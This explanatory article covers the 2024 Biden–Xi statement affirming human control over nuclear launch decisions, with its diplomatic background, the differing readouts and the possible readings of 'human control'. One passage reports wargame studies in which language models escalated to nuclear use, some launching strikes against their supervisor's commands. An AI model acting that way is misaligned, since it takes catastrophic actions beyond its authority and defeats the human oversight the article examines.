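# The 2024 Biden–Xi statement on human control over the use of nuclear weapons

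## Nuclear launch decisions, AI and US–China talks before Lima

On 16 November 2024 in Lima, Peru, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that this was the first time the two countries had made this statement (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting*, 2024).

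Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the system of people, procedures, sensors and networks that a nuclear-armed state uses to detect an attack, decide on nuclear use and send orders. A promise of human control can cover only the leader's decision, or also the steps before and after it. The texts that governments wrote between 2022 and 2024 did not always cover the same steps.

### From warning to launch

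American practice is better documented than China's. The U.S. Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, which set out the Biden administration's nuclear policy, describes the planning process. The president approves guidance on the use of nuclear weapons, and military staffs write plans to match it. The secretary of defense reviews and approves those plans with advice from the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other senior officials. Lawyers check the documents against the law of armed conflict. A president in a crisis therefore chooses mostly among options that other people prepared well in advance.

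If another state fired missiles at the United States, satellites with infrared sensors would detect the heat of the rocket engines soon after ignition. Ground radars would detect the missiles some minutes later, when they climbed above the horizon, providing a second reading by a different physical method.

Officers at warning centres then assess what the signals mean. They ask whether the sensors are working, whether the satellite and radar data agree, how many missiles are in flight and where they are likely to land. If they judge the threat to be real, they bring the president and senior advisers into an emergency conference. Commanders describe the attack, go through the response options and say how much time is left. The president can ask questions, pick an option or wait.

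To order a launch, the president reads out a code from a card. Officers at a command centre check the code and send a short encrypted message to the missile crews, submarines and bombers. The code confirms only who gave the order, not whether it is sensible. The crews compare the message with their own codes and launch if the two match, and nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch.

In the United States, the president alone decides whether to launch nuclear weapons. Advisers can argue against an order, but it does not need approval from Congress or the secretary of defense, and neither can veto it. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Biden's Nuclear Posture Review Fails to Reduce the Nuclear Threat* (2022), Tara Drozdenko, who directs the advocacy group's global security work, criticised Biden for passing up the chance to end this sole authority.

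Much less is public about China. Its nuclear forces answer to the Central Military Commission, the Communist Party's top military body, which Xi chairs. Outsiders do not know whether he could order a launch alone or would need the commission's agreement. China's stated policy is no first use, meaning it would never be the first to use nuclear weapons in a conflict. Chinese officials urged the other nuclear powers to adopt the same policy in 2024, as BusinessLIVE (2024) noted in a Reuters report from Lima. Under this policy, a Chinese leader would consider a launch only after a nuclear attack, but it leaves open what counts as an attack, particularly whether missiles still in the air do.

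### Launch on warning

Launch on warning means launching nuclear weapons after sensors detect an attack but before it lands. Its attraction is that an enemy knows where land-based missile silos are, so a government that waits may lose the missiles in them. A missile from another continent takes about half an hour to arrive, and one from a submarine close to the coast can take less than half that. The leader has to decide in the time left after detection, assessment and the emergency conference, and early enough for the order to be sent and the missiles fired.

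In the posture review, the Department of Defense wrote that the United States keeps the capability to launch while under attack but does not rely on it, because its forces can absorb a first strike and still respond. It also wrote that a president would have time for full deliberation in the most plausible scenarios. In *The Failures of Biden's Nuclear Posture Review*, the Union of Concerned Scientists gave the administration some credit for not relying on launch under attack, since a president could then wait until after the missiles had hit. But it objected that the force posture as a whole still allows for a case in which the president has ten minutes between the first warning and the explosions.

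American policy does not require a fast launch, but American forces permit one, so a president warned of a large attack could choose to launch quickly but would have very little time to decide. Chinese leaders may be moving towards a similar position. The Pentagon estimated that China had about 500 operational warheads and would probably have more than 1,000 by 2030, with much of the force at higher readiness, according to BusinessLIVE. The United States had 1,770 deployed warheads. Launching on warning requires forces that can launch quickly, but higher readiness does not show that a government plans to do so.

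### Where AI could enter

Militaries are interested in AI partly because leaders have so little time to make a launch decision. If software can sort sensor data in seconds instead of minutes, the leader has more time to decide. Most of the uses militaries are considering are decision support, in which software gathers, filters or ranks information and options for a human who decides.

AI could be used at almost every step. Planners could use it to draft and compare attack options. Warning officers could use it to merge satellite and radar data, discard false signals and estimate the chance that an attack is real. Advisers could use it to rank responses during the emergency conference. After the decision, operators could use it to route the order through damaged networks or watch for intruders. Watching for intruders would help with a known weakness, since NC3 systems are open to cyberattack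 and still contain obsolete technology, as Crawford argued in *The Need for an International Law-Informed Code of Conduct*. A designer could also connect a warning system directly to the launch order and leave the leader out. The other uses leave the decision to a person but change what that person sees. People tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, which researchers call automation bias.

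*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) cites the Pentagon's Joint All-Domain Command and Control programme as an example of where militaries are introducing AI. The programme is meant to link the sensors and commanders of all the armed services so that commanders can decide faster. The Pentagon's 2022 strategy for it has three parts: sense, make sense and act. AI belongs mainly to the second, where it takes in, organises and analyses information with increasing speed and autonomy. The fourth of the strategy's five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) into the programme.

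This is evidence of the Pentagon's plans more than of working systems. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, also cited a 2025 report by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress. The report recommended that the Pentagon develop a framework to guide investment in the version of the programme that includes allies, and to measure its progress. That suggests the department could not yet show how far it had got. The plan to join NC3 to a network that uses AI shows that the Pentagon intends to bring the two closer together in the steps before a launch decision, but not that an AI system now filters the warnings that reach the president.

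Some researchers have tested how language models might act in place of an adviser or leader. In a 2024 experiment summarised by Fujimoto and Benz, Rivera and colleagues told five off-the-shelf models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, to act as the military or foreign policy decision-makers of imaginary states. The models could send messages, negotiate trade agreements, carry out cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons, while another model generated the consequences. Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but all five models escalated to a statistically significant degree at the start, sometimes suddenly, and in rare runs most of them chose violent or nuclear options. In 2025, Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in twelve newer models, including nuclear strikes that a model launched against its supervisor's commands. Both teams ran games with commercial chatbots, and neither tested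 a military command system. The results are still a reason to care whether AI writes the advice a leader receives, as well as whether a human takes the decision.

### The "informing and executing" formula

Well before American officials publicly raised the question with China, the United States had backed wording that covered more than the decision to use nuclear weapons. On 29 July 2022, France, the United Kingdom and the United States submitted a working paper, *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States*, to the review conference of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which opened in New York three days later. In it, they promised "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" their own governments' decisions to use nuclear weapons.

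Informing a decision includes the sensors, assessment and advice that precede it, and executing it includes the authenticated order and the launch. The pledge therefore requires a person to stay involved in every critical action before and after the decision, which is much more than promising that a person will decide. The three governments did not define which actions are critical, however, so it is unclear whether using software to discard a false radar return would count. They also described the pledge as consistent with long-standing policy, so by their own account it required no change in practice. In the same list, they committed to keeping procedures that give leaders enough time to gather information and consider their options in a crisis.

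The Congressional Research Service's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022) dates the release of the unclassified posture review to 27 October 2022, about three months after the public pledge to other states. In the review, the Department of Defense promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to "initiate and terminate" nuclear use. The working paper had not separately mentioned ending a nuclear exchange.

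The United States then asked other countries to sign up. In February 2023 the Dutch and South Korean governments held a summit in The Hague on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). There, on 16 February, the US State Department unveiled a draft Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. It was to be a political commitment, a public promise between governments that is not legally binding. The draft repeated the nuclear clause almost word for word, now as something that all "States should" do, as the Washington Examiner reported in *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say*.

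By late October 2023, the State Department had not announced that any other state had endorsed the US declaration, according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), an article that Cambridge University Press published for the American Society of International Law. China was, however, among the 57 governments that agreed on the Hague summit's own, milder "call to action", as was every other permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia, which the hosts had not invited.

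On 1 November 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris announced that 32 states had endorsed a revised declaration, which no longer contained the nuclear clause. Steene and Jenks (2023) reproduced the new text with a commentary in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. The declaration's ten measures include legal review, testing, training and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways, and none mentions nuclear weapons. Steene, a Pentagon adviser who helped to develop the declaration, and Jenks explained that it applies to decision support as well as to weapons. It therefore still covers some of the software that could feed a nuclear decision, but only under general rules about care and testing, and it does not require a human to control the actions around a launch.

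Many of the signatories objected to the clause because they were reluctant to legitimise nuclear weapons by agreeing to constrain them, as Depp explained in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024). The objection did not come from governments that wanted to automate their arsenals. A state that has no nuclear weapons and wants them abolished can see a rule on how to launch them properly as an endorsement. The clause was dropped, and the number of endorsing states grew to more than 50 by March 2024.

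Depp, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security in Washington, thought the loss made little difference to American policy, because the United States had already committed itself in the posture review. He wanted the P5 to adopt the clause instead. The P5 are the five permanent members of the Security Council, which are also the five nuclear-weapon states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises. There was some precedent for a joint statement, since in January 2022 the leaders of all five, including Xi, had affirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Depp expected resistance from Russia, which in his view champions nuclear systems that blur the line of human control. He also pointed out that India, Pakistan and Israel had made no statement on the subject.

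### Woodside, Geneva and the American request

At the same time, Washington and Beijing opened a channel on AI in general. Biden and Xi met at Woodside, near San Francisco, on 15 November 2023. According to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024), the two presidents recognised that they had to deal with the dangers of advanced AI and make the technology safer. The statement's account of the meeting does not mention nuclear weapons. The two governments also resumed official talks on nuclear arms in November 2023, but these soon stalled, and China suspended them in July 2024.

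The United States made its request in public on 2 May 2024, when Paul Dean, a senior State Department official for arms control, told an online briefing that Washington "would welcome a similar statement by China and the Russian Federation", as The Japan Times (2024) reported. He called human control an extremely important norm of responsible behaviour and said such a statement would be very welcome "in a P5 context", according to The Edge Malaysia.

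Dean described the American pledge more narrowly than the written version did. In remarks that Fox News quoted, he said that in the event of nuclear employment, "that decision would only be made by a human being", and that the United States would never defer the decision to AI. He did not mention the steps that inform and execute the decision. The omission may have been only shorthand in a spoken briefing, since he also referred to the joint position with Britain and France. Still, a Chinese official who took him literally could have concluded that a sentence about the decision alone would satisfy Washington.

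Twelve days later, on 14 May, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their first intergovernmental dialogue on AI. In Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), the Chinese foreign ministry announced that the meeting would carry out the consensus the two presidents had reached at the San Francisco summit and cover topics including the technological risks of AI and global governance. Yang Tao of the foreign ministry co-chaired the meeting with Seth Center of the State Department and Tarun Chhabra of the White House, according to a translation of the Chinese account on Geopolitechs.

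The White House listed the participants in the Geneva talks in a follow-up to its announcement, also titled *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024). It named US officials from the White House and the State and Commerce Departments. For China, it named the foreign ministry, the ministries and agencies for science, industry, economic planning and the internet, and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. It named no defence ministry or military body for either country, which fits BusinessLIVE's report that the talks are not believed to have touched on nuclear weapons decisions.

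Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) reports that the Chinese foreign ministry described the exchange in those terms. It also reports that Chinese representatives objected to American "restrictions and suppression" in the field of AI. The American measures included strict export controls meant to keep China from getting advanced chips and other technology. The meeting produced no decisions, deliverables or joint statement, according to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024), but it did establish that the two governments would discuss AI risk while their nuclear talks were making no progress.

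### The Seoul blueprint

The nuclear clause returned at the second REAIM summit, held in Seoul on 9 and 10 September 2024. Representatives from 96 countries attended, and 61 of those countries endorsed a non-binding "Blueprint for Action", according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit*. The endorsing states agreed to maintain "human control and involvement for all actions" concerning nuclear weapons employment, as quoted in abridged form in GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024). Those words match the 2022 formula of the three Western nuclear powers. Many states without nuclear weapons thus accepted in Seoul the kind of clause that other non-nuclear states had kept out of the American declaration ten months earlier.

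China did not endorse the blueprint. Fortune ran AFP's report under the headline *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024), but a missing signature does not prove that China objected to the part on nuclear weapons. The blueprint covered other subjects, including legal reviews of military AI and the governance of data, as RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, pointed out. About 30 governments declined to endorse it, and a government could do so over any part of the text. China was not rejecting the forum itself, because it had endorsed the modest call to action in The Hague (DW, *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use*).

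More direct evidence of Chinese reluctance came from GZERO Media, which reported during the summit that the White House had earlier disclosed China's refusal to commit to keeping nuclear decisions under human control. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (2024), written after Lima, again described Beijing as having resisted a public declaration until then. In October 2024, a US national security memorandum barred the use of AI to get around existing launch protocols. When Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November, less than ten weeks after the Seoul summit, China had still not joined the American, British and French pledge or any later text that repeated it.

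## What the two governments said in Lima

Biden and Xi met on the afternoon of 16 November at Xi's hotel in Lima, where both were attending the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. They talked for 90 minutes, according to the American station The Public's Radio (2024). It was their last meeting before Donald Trump took office in January. Each government published its own summary of the meeting, called a readout, and neither signed the other's, so no single document records what they agreed about nuclear weapons. China's foreign ministry and state news agency published two further versions within hours, so the sentence about human control exists in one American text and three Chinese ones.

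### Four versions of one sentence

The White House readout has a three-sentence paragraph on AI in the middle. In the first sentence, the two leaders affirmed that they should address AI's risks, make the technology safer, cooperate across borders and promote "AI for good for all". In the second, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". In the third, they stressed the need to weigh the risks of military AI carefully and develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner". The second sentence does not mention AI, so only the sentences around it show that it concerns AI.

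*President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), the account from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, runs to well over a thousand words, most of them on Xi's view of the relationship. In the English version, the two presidents "stressed" the need for human control where the White House had "affirmed" it, and the rest of the sentence is identical. The ministry placed this sentence last among the points of substance, before the closing courtesies and a note of who attended. It left out the sentence on military AI and the phrases about addressing AI risks and improving AI safety, but kept the parts about dialogue, UN resolutions, cooperation and AI for good.

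An hour and a half later, the Chinese government's website posted a two-sentence Xinhua news item, *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024). Its sentence on nuclear weapons matches the ministry's except that it adds "instead of AI" after "human control". Neither government's readout includes those words, and both leave the contrast with AI to context. Xinhua put cooperation in the headline rather than the nuclear point.

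China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs then published a longer statement by its spokesperson, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024). This time the two presidents "affirmed" the need for human control. The statement also included the passages on AI risk, AI safety and prudent military development that were missing from that morning's readout. The spokesperson listed the whole paragraph among the "common understandings" the leaders had reached.

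| Text | Time on the page | Verb for human control | "Instead of AI" | AI risks and safety | Prudent military AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House readout | 16 November, no hour | affirmed | no | yes | yes |
| China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, readout | 17 November, 08:28 | stressed | no | no | no |
| Xinhua item | 17 November, 09:55 | stressed | yes | no | no |
| China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, spokesperson's overview | 17 November, 12:04 | affirmed | no | yes | yes |

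The Chinese times are presumably in Beijing time, 13 hours ahead of Lima, so the first readout would have come out on the evening of the meeting.

The spokesperson's overview follows the White House paragraph almost clause by clause. Most likely the two delegations had agreed on the wording in advance, although the ministry could also have drafted the overview from the American text. By early afternoon in Beijing, the Chinese government had publicly affirmed everything in the American paragraph on AI. But the spokesperson introduced the overview as "a bit more" on the meeting, and China did not revise the readout it had already released.

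An analysis for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, noted that Beijing put the nuclear line at the end of the main text, and suggested that this might reflect the reluctance described in earlier press reports. The structure of the text could also explain the placement, because the ministry set out Xi's views first, then Biden's, then the points they shared, with AI last. The omissions are somewhat better evidence of reluctance, because somebody in Beijing had to choose what to cut. But a government that objected to the sentence on military AI would be unlikely to publish it less than four hours later.

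### The Chinese wording

The contrast between "affirmed" and "stressed" disappears in Chinese. Han and Yang's report for Xinhua carried the Chinese original of the first readout, in which the whole AI paragraph is one sentence. Literally, the two heads of state "hold" that their governments have had a candid and constructive dialogue on AI governance and have co-sponsored each other's UN resolutions. They "affirm" (*queren*, 确认) that it is necessary to strengthen international cooperation and promote AI for good. The final clause is that they should maintain human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

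The Chinese sentence has no verb corresponding to "stressed". Grammatically, its nuclear clause could depend on either "affirm" or the "hold" at the start of the sentence. The ministry's translators broke this one sentence into four English ones and had to supply a verb for the last. They took similar liberties elsewhere. According to the Lowy Institute analysis, the Mandarin text has Xi speaking as "I", which is unusual for a Chinese readout, whereas the English text says "President Xi underscored" his points. The choice of "stressed" is therefore weak evidence of how firmly Beijing held the principle.

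The Chinese wording of the nuclear clause (应维持由人类控制核武器使用的决定) is slightly more ambiguous than the English. It most naturally means that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. It could also mean upholding a decision that humans control the use of nuclear weapons, which would cover more than the choice to use them. The ministry's two English texts and Xinhua's all have the narrower meaning, so there is no reason to think that Beijing intended the wider one.

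The Chinese original also has "AI governance" where the English has only "AI", but this difference does not affect the nuclear clause. The Chinese verb *weichi* (维持), like "maintain", means keeping up something that already exists. In both languages, then, the leaders described human control as already in place, not as a change that either of them had to make.

The clause was unusually specific for China. According to SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm peace research institute, China had advocated human control of "relevant weapon systems" at the United Nations in 2021, and it used that broader phrase again in a 2025 white paper.

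### Status

After Lima, each government published its own words in its own language and remained free to shorten or extend them, as the Chinese ministry did twice in one morning. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, therefore used the term loosely in calling the result a "joint statement". In January 2022, by contrast, the P5 leaders issued a single text on nuclear war under all their names.

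The term still has some basis. Both governments attributed the sentence to both leaders, and the English wording differs by one verb at most. Elsewhere in its readout, the White House was careful about attribution, writing that "President Biden" raised concerns about trade and cyberattacks and keeping "the two leaders" for views that Xi shared. Readers can also check what each side published. They could not do so after Trump and Xi met in November 2026, because an understanding on human involvement in military decisions appeared in no written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

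Neither readout contains an undertaking in the ordinary sense. By affirming a need, the two leaders said what they think should happen, without saying that they "will" do anything. The White House used the same phrase, "affirmed the need", for keeping military channels open. The sentence is at most a political commitment. The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, welcomed it within days as a step towards AI safety, but warned in the same post that it was not binding and might never lead to a formal agreement.

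The White House readout was more specific about illegal drugs and military contacts than about nuclear decisions, for which it listed no action and named no body. On drugs, the White House said China had already put 55 synthetic drugs and precursor chemicals under control, closed online platforms and companies, and made arrests. On military contacts, it named the talks that had resumed, including the Defense Policy Coordination Talks and meetings under a maritime safety agreement.

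Neither government defined "human control" or said which human must exercise it, and what the phrase requires in practice is still open to argument. They set no date for another meeting on AI and created no way for either side to check the other's compliance. They spoke warmly of staying in touch through diplomatic and military channels but assigned none of those channels to work out the details of the nuclear principle. In July 2026 there were still no agreed definitions or guidelines on AI in nuclear operations, and the main nuclear-armed states were not discussing how to put the principle into practice, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*.

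### Sullivan's briefing

Most of what is public about the American side's intentions comes from Sullivan, who took reporters' questions in Lima after the meeting. The White House transcript shows that he raised the nuclear sentence himself, calling it "an important step forward" on AI safety and risk. He said it was a first for the two countries and showed that they could manage risk in vital areas even while they competed. The United States had already made a broader pledge with Britain and France in 2022, so the new party was China. The Public's Radio reported that it was the first time China had made such a statement.

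A reporter asked how imminent the threat was and what the agreement would look like in practice. Sullivan answered the second question by saying "You need to start somewhere," with basic principles. He thought human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons was a good first step because it was a "straightforward proposition". He said the two governments could then build towards working together on reducing nuclear risk and on AI safety, which Biden and Xi had agreed to pursue at Woodside a year earlier.

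The danger he described was diplomatic and long-term. Two large nuclear powers, both with significant AI capability, might be unable to reach a "meeting of the minds" on anything in either field. He did not believe there was an imminent risk of anyone handing control of nuclear weapons to AI. By this account, the sentence mattered more as proof that the two governments could agree on something than for the conduct it ruled out.

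Another reporter asked whether Beijing's position had changed since it declined to endorse the Seoul blueprint two months earlier, and whether "nuclear risk reduction" meant arms control. Sullivan would not speak for Chinese decision-making. He said arms control is about how many weapons a state has and where it deploys them, while risk reduction, which included the Lima sentence, covers the practices by which states try to avoid mistakes and miscalculation. He added that he was "not projecting that there will be further steps", because China would decide for itself whether to take them.

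When a reporter said the two sides had obviously negotiated the sentence ahead of time, Sullivan did not dispute it. "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today," he answered. In his 2026 essay, he wrote that the sentence had taken more than a year to negotiate, against Chinese scepticism about American risk-reduction proposals and despite Russian opposition to similar language in multilateral bodies. Lima came a year and a day after Woodside, so if Sullivan's memory is exact, American officials were already seeking something like this sentence by the time of the earlier summit and left without it. No Chinese official has given a comparable account, and Sullivan has an obvious interest in presenting the result as hard-won.

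A reporter asked Sullivan whether he had any assurance that Trump would implement the AI agreement or anything else from the meeting. "No, obviously not," Sullivan replied. He explained that an incoming administration does not give assurances to the one it replaces, and that Trump's team would make its own decisions. He expected some of the work on China and on alliances to carry over naturally, but would not predict which parts.

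The Lowy Institute analysis also attributed to Sullivan the view that significant work would be needed through military channels to develop the principle. In the White House transcript, he urges both sides to keep their militaries talking through the transition, but he doesn't give the militaries any task concerning AI or nuclear decisions. His concessions are the most reliable part of the briefing, because he made them while promoting a success for a president with two months left in office. He told reporters that the sentence was not a response to an immediate danger, did not guarantee a next step and did not have the next administration's backing.

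### What the press made of it

Most news organisations reported something stronger than either readout. Reuters' story opened by saying the two leaders had agreed that people, rather than AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's headline shortened this to *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms* (2024). Further down, Reuters quoted the White House sentence in full and noted that an official Chinese summary echoed it, that the Chinese foreign ministry had not immediately commented, and that it was unclear whether talks or action would follow. The Bangkok Post's version, *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024), attributed the claim in its headline by ending with "White House says".

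The word "agreed" in these headlines came from Sullivan, who told reporters that the White House readout would state the point "as an agreement", although the readout's verb was "affirmed". The words "not AI" are a fair inference from the surrounding sentences, and Xinhua drew the same one. "Control nuclear arms" is less accurate, because controlling a weapon includes how a military stores, targets and fires it, whereas the two leaders spoke only of the decision to use it.

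The biggest change in the news coverage was to turn a stated need into a promise. Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won't give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024) reported that neither country would turn over control of nuclear weapons to AI programmes, and attributed this to the White House, which had not written it. GZERO Media said that humans "would" make any decision to deploy nuclear weapons and called the outcome a "big victory" for Biden, under a headline saying that China had said no to AI-powered nukes. A reader of these stories could reasonably have believed that the two governments had agreed to a ban.

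Other coverage was more restrained. DW's *Biden, Xi Jinping meet for the last time at Peru summit* (2024) led with Xi's readiness to work with Trump, arguably the bigger news that weekend. Three weeks later, *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024) stayed close to the readouts, describing the leaders as "jointly affirming" the need for human control.

The looser version persisted, even among specialists. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired American lieutenant general, cited Lima as evidence of a growing consensus that AI must never supplant human judgment in the "authorization or execution" of nuclear launches. The caption to the photograph of Biden and Xi beside his article went further than he did, stating that the two men had agreed to this in Lima. Execution is part of the formula that the United States, Britain and France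 adopted in 2022, but neither the American nor the Chinese account of the Lima meeting mentions it.

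## What human control over the decision covers

Biden and Xi did not define "human control", so what their statement rules out depends on how much a person must do for a decision to count as human. On the weakest reading, a human only has to give the final order. A president who approves a recommendation on a screen would meet that standard, even with thirty seconds to think and no other information.

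On a stricter reading of the statement, human control requires that the leader have enough time and independent information to refuse a launch that a machine recommends. Information is independent if it reaches the leader by some route other than that machine. In practice, the leader must be able to find out in time if the machine is wrong.

The most demanding reading requires humans to stay involved in every action that informs or executes the decision, including assessing the warning, preparing the options and sending the order. The United States, Britain and France promised this in 2022. They also promised to give leaders enough time, so a state that kept all of these promises would give its leader a real choice as well.

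### What the Lima words secure

The Lima statement covers only the final order. It concerns "the decision to use nuclear weapons", not the warning or advice that comes before it, and neither leader mentioned the time or information available to the person deciding. Xinhua's addition of "instead of AI" fits this reading, because it contrasts a human making the decision with AI making it.

If a government left only the final order to a human, nobody could show from the text that it had violated the statement. It is reasonable to argue that "control" should mean more than this, because a leader who cannot realistically refuse has little control, but neither government has publicly adopted that view.

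On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, which goes further than the Biden–Xi statement by calling for human control and oversight of NC3 systems themselves, including those that contain AI. The United States voted against it and China abstained, according to RSIS. They may have had reasons unrelated to the wider wording, but that wording does not have their joint support. The states that voted for the resolution still have to agree on what human control and oversight mean.

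In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) call "human-in-the-loop" a vague label that does not describe how systems behave. Their example is an attack drone that switches between human-authorised and AI-executed modes during a mission. They would require extra oversight wherever machine learning is necessary to a system and contributes to using lethal force or advising on it, whether or not a human supervises. They write about battlefield weapons, but under the same test, software that advises a president on nuclear options would need extra oversight even though the president decides.

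### Five cases

The readings differ most clearly when applied to particular uses of AI. The Lima sentence is not legally binding, so "forbidden" in the table means inconsistent with its wording.

| Case | A human gives the final order (Lima) | A human has a real choice | Humans take part in every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI reports an attack and a leader approves retaliation within minutes | allowed | forbidden unless the leader can check the report another way | forbidden unless people also assess the warning |
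| Software ranks strike options and hides some | allowed | forbidden unless the leader can find out what is missing | forbidden unless people review the full list |
| A pre-set system launches if the leaders are dead, with no human involved | forbidden, though a government could dispute it | forbidden | forbidden |
| The same system, with duty officers who give the order | allowed | doubtful | doubtful |
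| An autonomous cyber operation disables the rival's NC3 | not covered | not covered | not covered |
| Conventional AI weapons strike nuclear forces | not covered | not covered | not covered |

If an AI warning system reports incoming missiles with high confidence and the leader approves retaliation four minutes later, the Lima statement allows this because a person made the decision. Whether the leader had a real choice depends on what other information was available, such as a radar reading that had not passed through the AI or the assessment of an officer who had looked at the raw data. If one program merges the satellite and radar data, the leader may believe that two systems agree when the warning comes from only one.

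Software that hides strike options is harder to judge, because military staffs already narrow the list for an American president. But a president can ask a general why there is no smaller option, and the general can answer. If a program dropped that option because of how its designers had weighted civilian deaths or speed, the president and advisers might not know it had existed. Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that advisory systems can shape lethal decisions without executing them, and can drift over time in ways operators don't detect. The Lima statement allows all of this as long as the leader picks from the list.

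The Soviet Union built the best-known example of a pre-set system, called Perimeter, and put it on duty in 1985. David Hoffman described it in *The Dead Hand* (2009), a history of the late Cold War arms race. Soviet leaders could switch the system on in a crisis. If its sensors then detected signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and it had lost contact with the military command, it would pass launch authority to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could then fire command rockets that would fly over the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles. Soviet planners had considered and rejected a fully automatic version.

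Perimeter would satisfy the Lima statement if duty officers were in the bunker, although officers following standing instructions after losing contact with everyone else would have little real choice. Without the officers, it would be the clearest violation among the five cases. The Lima text does not mention decisions made in advance, so a government could argue that the leader made the decision when switching the system on. That argument is weak because the machine would determine whether the conditions for launch had been met, which is a large part of the decision.

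Russia took no part in the Lima statement, and neither the United States nor China is known to operate an automated nuclear response system. But in 2019, the American defence academics Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed one based on AI in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, because they worried that new weapons would leave a president too little time to respond. The Lima statement therefore rules out a system that had been seriously proposed, though no government had announced plans to build it.

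The cyber case falls outside all three readings. An AI agent that shut down a rival's command network would not be using a nuclear weapon, and even the promise to keep humans involved in every step covers only a state's own nuclear decisions. But the attack could destroy the rival's human control, because its leader would lose the information needed to decide and might mistake the blackout for the start of a nuclear strike. The first Trump administration's 2018 posture review listed attacks on American nuclear command and warning systems among the non-nuclear attacks that could lead the United States to consider nuclear use.

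The statement also doesn't cover conventional attacks on nuclear forces, which have already happened. On 1 June 2025, Ukraine sent more than 100 drones against Russian air bases that housed nuclear-capable bombers. Ukraine's security service said AI helped guide drones that lost their signal. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, but another government losing its missiles or submarines might fear losing its ability to retaliate. The risk grows if the weapons choose their own targets. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a patrol system that could mistake warning shots for an attack and return fire. Only the Lima paragraph's general sentence about developing military AI prudently is relevant to these risks.

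### Whether the person at the end is a safeguard

Requiring a person to give the final order is a safeguard only if that person sometimes refuses. Many experiments on automation bias suggest that people often accept an automated system's recommendation.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick ran one of the standard experiments on automation bias (*Does automation bias decision-making?*, 1999). In it, 80 students did a simulated flight task that involved watching gauges and responding to events. Some of them had a computer aid that flagged events and recommended actions. The experimenters told them that the gauges were always right and that the aid was highly, but not perfectly, reliable. When the aid failed to flag an event that the gauges showed, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid recommended an action that the gauges contradicted,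 students followed it about 65% of the time.

Horowitz and Kahn later tested a task closer to military work in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among people who knew more. This is a concern for nuclear decisions because a head of government may well have heard a lot about AI but know little about how a particular system fails.

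Neither experiment tested a launch decision. A president who might be about to kill millions of people has much more reason to doubt a screen than a student has. But the students had a second instrument in front of them that they knew was correct, and a president may not have one.

People have also refused to believe a machine. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning centre near Moscow, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, even though the computer rated the information as highly reliable. He later explained that he distrusted the new system and thought an American first strike would involve far more than five missiles. Ground radar did not show an attack. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from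 high clouds for the glow of rocket engines.

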